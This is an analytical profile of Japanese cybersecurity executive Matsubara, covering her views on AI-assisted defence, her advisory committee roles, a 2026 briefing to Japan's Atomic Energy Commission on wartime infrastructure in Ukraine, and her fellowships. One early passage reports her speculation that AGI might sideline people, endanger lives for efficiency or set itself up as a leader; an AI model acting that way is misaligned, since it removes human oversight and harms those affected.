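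She went further in the Food Digital interview, which took place after the attack on the drinks company Asahi in autumn 2025. Procurement Magazine (2026) printed it in April, and Cyber Magazine ran it again in July. She said defenders "have no choice but to take advantage of AI to keep pace", because generative AI has made attacks easier to launch. She wanted them to automate at least part of their work, including analysing logs and phishing, detecting threats and drafting incident reports. She was also concerned about security staff, who face growing demands around the clock and burn out.

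She said NTT had used machine learning for about a decade to spot unusual behaviour, and had recently added generative AI to assess threats. Her main example was a 2023 test by NTT Security in which OpenAI's GPT-4 told phishing sites from legitimate ones with more than 98 per cent accuracy, against 86.7 per cent for the older GPT-3.5.

That is a large improvement, but test accuracy can be misleading. If one website in a thousand is a phishing site and a model wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate sites, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every phishing site it caught, and people would have to check them. The result was also old by the time the magazines printed it in 2026, and the models tested were much weaker than current ones. Her examples are mostly about fraud and routine office work. She doesn't discuss AI systems that find and exploit software flaws on their own, which would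 put more pressure on defenders than better phishing emails.

She talked to SecurityWeek about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with reasoning abilities comparable to a person's. She compared early generative AI to a baby that makes mistakes and needs its parents to feed it, with data and better design as the food. She said generative AI had already begun to outpace coders, consultants, lawyers and doctors at some of their work, and that AGI would speed this up.

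She also thought that AGI might come to see people as an obstacle to progress and exclude them from decisions. It could endanger lives for the sake of efficiency, or set itself up as a political or religious leader while ignoring emotions and cultural contexts missing from its data. To guard against these risks, she thought humans must "stay in the loop" and give the technology clear principles.

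She does not explain how people would keep that position against a system capable of removing them. Her advice to defenders illustrates the difficulty, because if attackers move so fast that security teams must automate their work, those teams will also be tempted to drop human checks that slow the response. Partial automation, which she recommended to Food Digital, is a reasonable compromise for now, but she does not say which decisions should stay with people.

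## Fellowships and advice to governments

Alongside her company posts, Matsubara has sat on advisory bodies for the Japanese and Singaporean governments, briefed Japan's Atomic Energy Commission and held fellowships at six British and American research institutes since 2012. These roles differ greatly as evidence of influence. Committee members can usually comment on drafts and argue a point over several meetings, though officials are free to ignore them. An invitation to give one briefing shows that officials wanted to hear about a subject. A fellowship shows that an institute thinks well of her, and governments normally have no say in it.

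### Official committees

Matsubara served on the Japanese government's "cybersecurity R&D policy committee" from 2014 to 2018, according to her biographies at Lawfare and ISIC Japan. Both biographies use the same wording, so they probably come from one text. Neither gives the committee's Japanese name.

The most likely candidate is a committee under the cabinet. Until January 2015, a council of ministers and outside experts set information security policy. An organisation chart published by the Japan Network Security Association shows a committee on technology strategy (技術戦略専門委員会) under that council. The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters then took over, and a later chart, from a talk by NISC's deputy head, shows a committee on research and development strategy (研究開発戦略専門調査会) in much the same place. Someone who served from 2014 to 2018 could have started on the first committee and continued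 on the second. The dates and subject fit, but ministries also run their own research panels, so the match is not certain.

If it is right, her role was fairly modest. The chief cabinet secretary chaired the headquarters, whose members were ministers and up to ten outside experts. The research committee was one level below, alongside committees on critical infrastructure and training. Her biographies don't credit her with any particular proposal or report from those four years.

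However, she changed employers at least twice in that time, from Hitachi Systems to Intel and then to Palo Alto Networks. A seat meant for a company would normally have passed to a colleague when she left, so the government probably chose her for her own knowledge.

Matsubara is a member of the international advisory panel for Singapore's National Cybersecurity R&D Programme, according to her 2025 SICW profile. The profile is better evidence than an ordinary speaker biography because the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore runs both the programme and the conference that published it. It doesn't include the date she joined or any advice she gave. She had previously worked in Singapore for Palo Alto Networks.

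Both seats concern research, which is slightly surprising for someone with no recorded technical training. Presumably she was there to explain what governments and companies needed from researchers. That work is useful, but it is quite different from deciding what a government may do to an attacker's computers.

Matsubara is not listed as a member of two Japanese government panels on the active cyber defence laws. The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes for June 2024 list 17 members of the panel that did preparatory work for the laws, including lawyers, professors, newspaper executives and a vice president of NTT. Another NTT vice president sat on the panel on putting the laws into effect, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes for October 2025. Both men were also directors of ICT-ISAC, an industry body for sharing information about attacks. Matsubara may have helped them prepare, but senior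 executives formally represented NTT on the laws.

She has probably never testified before the Diet, Japan's parliament. Her biographies mention no testimony, and one is detailed enough to give the number of her commendation coins.

### The Atomic Energy Commission briefing

The Atomic Energy Commission advises the Japanese government on nuclear policy. On 16 June 2026 Matsubara briefed it on attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the commission's minutes, she began by saying that she was not a nuclear expert and had nothing to offer on the safety of nuclear power itself. She discussed the services a nuclear plant needs to deliver power, such as telecommunications, the grid, finance and transport, and what had happened to them in Ukraine.

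Before the invasion, Ukrainian companies mainly had to worry about their networks. Russian cyberattacks increased from the autumn of 2021, which Matsubara thinks gave Ukraine warning and time to improve its defences. After the invasion, the companies also faced missiles and drones, and disruptive cyberattacks mattered less by comparison as the war went on. By June 2024, Ukraine had lost 90 per cent of its thermal generating capacity and 45 per cent of its hydroelectric capacity. In 2025, there were 612 missile and drone attacks on energy facilities.

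This complicates the lesson of her earlier work on Ukraine, where good cyber defence had kept services running despite attacks by hackers. Cyber defence can't stop missiles, and power companies can't shoot them down themselves.

Her slides give an estimated repair cost of $588 billion as of December 2025, about three times Ukraine's annual economic output. The figure appears under a heading about private companies, but it can't be mainly their bill. The damage she itemised for the commission was 21 per cent of output for the railways, a little over 13 per cent for power and energy, and 1 per cent for telecommunications, or roughly 35 per cent altogether. Rebuilding often costs more than the value of what was lost, but the total presumably also covers housing and much else.

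The talk centred on casualties among workers. By her figures, more than 1,000 people were injured at work in Ukraine in 2025 and more than 200 were killed. The private power company DTEK lost over 300 employees in the first three years of the war. Ukrainian Railways had lost over 1,000 by April 2026, though that number includes employees who died at the front.

Matsubara explained why the work was so dangerous. During an air raid, at least two people have to stay in the control room of a thermal power station to regulate the output while their colleagues take shelter. Repair crews risk a "double tap", a second strike timed to hit the people who come to help after the first. DTEK carried out 16,001 repairs in three years, sometimes ten at the same spot, and she wondered how anyone keeps up morale when today's repair may be destroyed tomorrow.

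Ukraine had not planned for any of this and chose which facilities to defend to the last only after the invasion. It then had too few interceptor missiles to defend them, so companies turned to passive protection in three layers: sandbags, concrete walls and, for the most important sites, reinforced concrete. Constant power cuts slow heavy construction, and Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, has put only one of its nearly 100 substations underground.

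Near the end, Matsubara gave her most useful example for a nuclear audience in answer to the chairman. Despite repeated government requests, Energoatom, the state company that owns Ukraine's nuclear plants, had not ordered its first layer of protection by the time Ukrenergo had finished 90 per cent of its own. Energoatom was also the subject of a corruption scandal in 2025. Matsubara asked whether a government could leave such work to companies or should impose the same rules on all of them and pay for it.

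Matsubara didn't say outright who should pay, but most of her evidence supports public funding. Ukrainian companies pay for repairs themselves while their revenue stagnates. The government also requires mobile operators to keep service going through long power cuts, so they need generators and fuel at their base stations. A large store of fuel is a fire hazard if a drone hits it, but she accepted that the rule was necessary. Her employer, NTT, would face similar costs in a war and so has an interest in who pays, although the case for public funding is strong anyway when the threat is a foreign army.

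She also described a newer danger from the war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran in February 2026. On 1 March, drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which was a party to the war, and knocked out payment, taxi and food delivery services. Ukraine had saved its government records in 2022 by moving them to AWS. Storing a copy abroad can still protect data, but the Gulf attacks show that this protection depends on how safe the host country is.

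### What she recommended for Japan

Matsubara mainly recommended that Japan draw up a national continuity plan in peacetime. Japanese infrastructure companies already have detailed plans for earthquakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks, and regulations require them to keep services running. She asked whether those requirements still made sense under bombardment, and wanted the Self-Defense Forces, regulators and companies to decide together who would protect what. Specialists from each industry would have to contribute, because no one understands every industry.

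The occasion was the government's revision of its three main national security documents, due by December 2026. One of them, the National Defense Strategy, promises an "effective response" to attacks on critical infrastructure. According to Matsubara, only the active cyber defence laws had given that phrase legal content, and no comparable laws dealt with missiles or drones.

Ogasawara, a former diplomat advising the commission, said that the public would no longer be satisfied with such vague language, and asked what duties or incentives companies should have in wartime. Matsubara cited Article 103 of the Self-Defense Forces Law, which deals with cooperation between the forces and private businesses in an emergency. She said it left out defence manufacturers and critical infrastructure companies, as she had written in the July issue of the magazine *Voice*. She wanted the government to review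 the law and work out how to protect the people who stay behind to keep the economy going.

Ogasawara had also asked about Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which he considered the most important lesson for the Japanese nuclear industry. Matsubara did not address the question, which was consistent with her opening disclaimer but left the commission without an answer on the wartime risk closest to its work.

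Matsubara thought Japan should prepare now because of a possible war over Taiwan. In January 2024 the US government announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group it links to China, had got into American telecommunications, energy, transport and water networks, apparently so that it could shut them down in a crisis. Matsubara told the commission twice that there were no reports of the group in Japanese networks. She then cited Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, who had told an Okinawan broadcaster in 2025 that the group might already be in Okinawa. She treated his remark as a reason for vigilance, and without published evidence it supports little more than that.

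Matsubara acknowledged one of the limits of the comparison with Ukraine after another adviser, Aoto, noted that she had said little about international help. She replied that the American aid agency USAID had supplied much of the money and material for Ukraine's protective works until the US government dismantled it in 2025, and that Japan's aid agency had not fully replaced it. Ukraine also receives supplies by rail from its neighbours. Japan cannot do this because it is an island country, so it would have to find its own solution.

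She ended her talk with an appeal to redefine *tatakai*, the Japanese word for fighting. The word suggests combat when written with one character and a more general struggle when written with another. In surveys, Japanese people are much less willing than people in other countries to say they would fight for their country. Matsubara suspects they are thinking only of weapons. She wanted the word to include doing one's job so that other people can go on living.

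It is a humane idea, and one of the commissioners said it had given her pause. But the employees Matsubara described were risking their lives for a power company or a railway, and she did not discuss whether their Japanese counterparts could refuse, or what the state would owe their families. Okajima, another adviser, said the word itself bothered him and doubted that the public was paying attention. Matsubara answered that slogans don't work but familiar cases do, such as a hospital having to turn patients away or a favourite drink disappearing from the shops.

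The commission made no decision on any of this, and it could have done little with her main proposals because it does not write defence strategy or amend the Self-Defense Forces Law. The briefing is good evidence that officials outside her usual field wanted to hear from her. She told them that requests for such talks were increasing across the country.

### Research institutes

The six institutes that have given Matsubara fellowships since 2012 are all British or American. This suits her work for NTT, which is largely explaining Japan to people abroad. The fellowships' titles differ, but the arrangement is much the same. A specialist with a job elsewhere does occasional work for the institute and lets it use her name, and she can use its name in return.

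| Institute | Her title | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), London | Associate fellow for cyber | Recent biographies |
| National Bureau of Asian Research | Non-resident fellow | Recent and older biographies |
| Council on Geostrategy, London | International fellow | Its own recent profile |
| Pacific Forum, Honolulu | Adjunct fellow | Older biographies |
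| Henry Jackson Society, London | Associate fellow, Asia Studies Centre | Older biographies |
| Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA, Washington | Non-resident scholar | One older biography |

The change in NTT's name helps to date the biographies. Those that use the newer name, "NTT, Inc.", mention only her fellowships at the National Bureau of Asian Research, the Council on Geostrategy and IISS, a research institute on defence and security. The Council on Geostrategy places her IISS post in "Cyber Power and Future Conflict", presumably a fuller title for the same fellowship.

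Her other three posts may have lapsed. Pacific Forum and the Henry Jackson Society each have a page on her, but both pages still use NTT's old name, "NTT Corporation", and institutes are often slow to update such pages. The only mention of her post at Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA is in a National Bureau of Asian Research profile, which also uses the old name.

The longest of these affiliations was with Pacific Forum. She became a non-resident fellow after her research year in Honolulu and was an adjunct fellow by 2014, when Cyber Dialogue published her biography. Her papers most clearly connected with a fellowship are those she wrote for Pacific Forum in 2012 and 2013, on secrecy and the US-Japan alliance. Later profiles of her mostly mention work for other publishers, such as the 5G chapter for CSIS.

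Matsubara also used a fellowship to write about government policy. *How Japan's New Cybersecurity Strategy Will Bring the Country Up to Par*, which she wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in about 2018, discusses the outline of a strategy that the Japanese government was due to release that summer. Officials had published the outline partly to get comments from companies and the public. Matsubara was interested in what the strategy would do for Japanese companies, which, according to corporate data, were behind American and European ones in cybersecurity.

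The byline identified her only as an adjunct fellow at Pacific Forum. At about that time she was moving from Palo Alto Networks to NTT, and both companies sold security services to the kind of business she was writing about. Her term on the government's research committee also ran until 2018. The Pacific Forum title was accurate, but readers would have learned more from her employer's name. She had named her employer when she wrote for the same organisation while working at Intel.
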